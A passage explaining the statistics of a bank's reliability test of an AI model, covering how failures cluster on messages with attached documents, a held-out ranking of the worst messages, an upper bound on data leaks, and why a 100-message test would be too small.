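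The breakdown is the most useful part for the bank's engineers. Of the 240 failures, 160 came from just 20 messages with documents, 12 of which failed every time and 8 half the time. The other 80 came from 80 typed messages that failed once each. Messages with documents fail eight times as often on a single answer, but 5% of each kind fail at least once in ten attempts. The engineers can look for whatever the 20 documents have in common, but they have no similar lead for the typed failures. If the share of messages with documents rose from 20% to 40%, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.9% with no change in the model.

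The bank ranked messages by their first five answers to find the worst 1%, then counted those messages' failures in the other five answers. Using the first five for both steps would have inflated the share from 63% to 70%.

The bound on data leaks is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The denominator is the number of messages because a document that causes a leak once may well cause it every time. If the judge could recognize only half of such leaks, the bound would double to 0.3%. The bound also applies only to a type of failure that the bank named in advance, and all the unseen types together could be more common.

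A small test can't support most of this report. If the bank tested the same model on 100 messages with one answer each, it would have a 30% chance of seeing no failures, and even then the upper bound would be 3%, which is above the bank's limit. Only about 20 messages would include documents, too few to compare the settings, and only about one answer would be harmful, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. With one answer per message, the bank couldn't estimate the result of ten attempts or the share of failures from the worst messages. The upper bound on data leaks would be 3%, or 30,000 per million messages. The bank could still state its question and prompt source, and it could rule out a failure rate as high as 10% before paying for a larger test.
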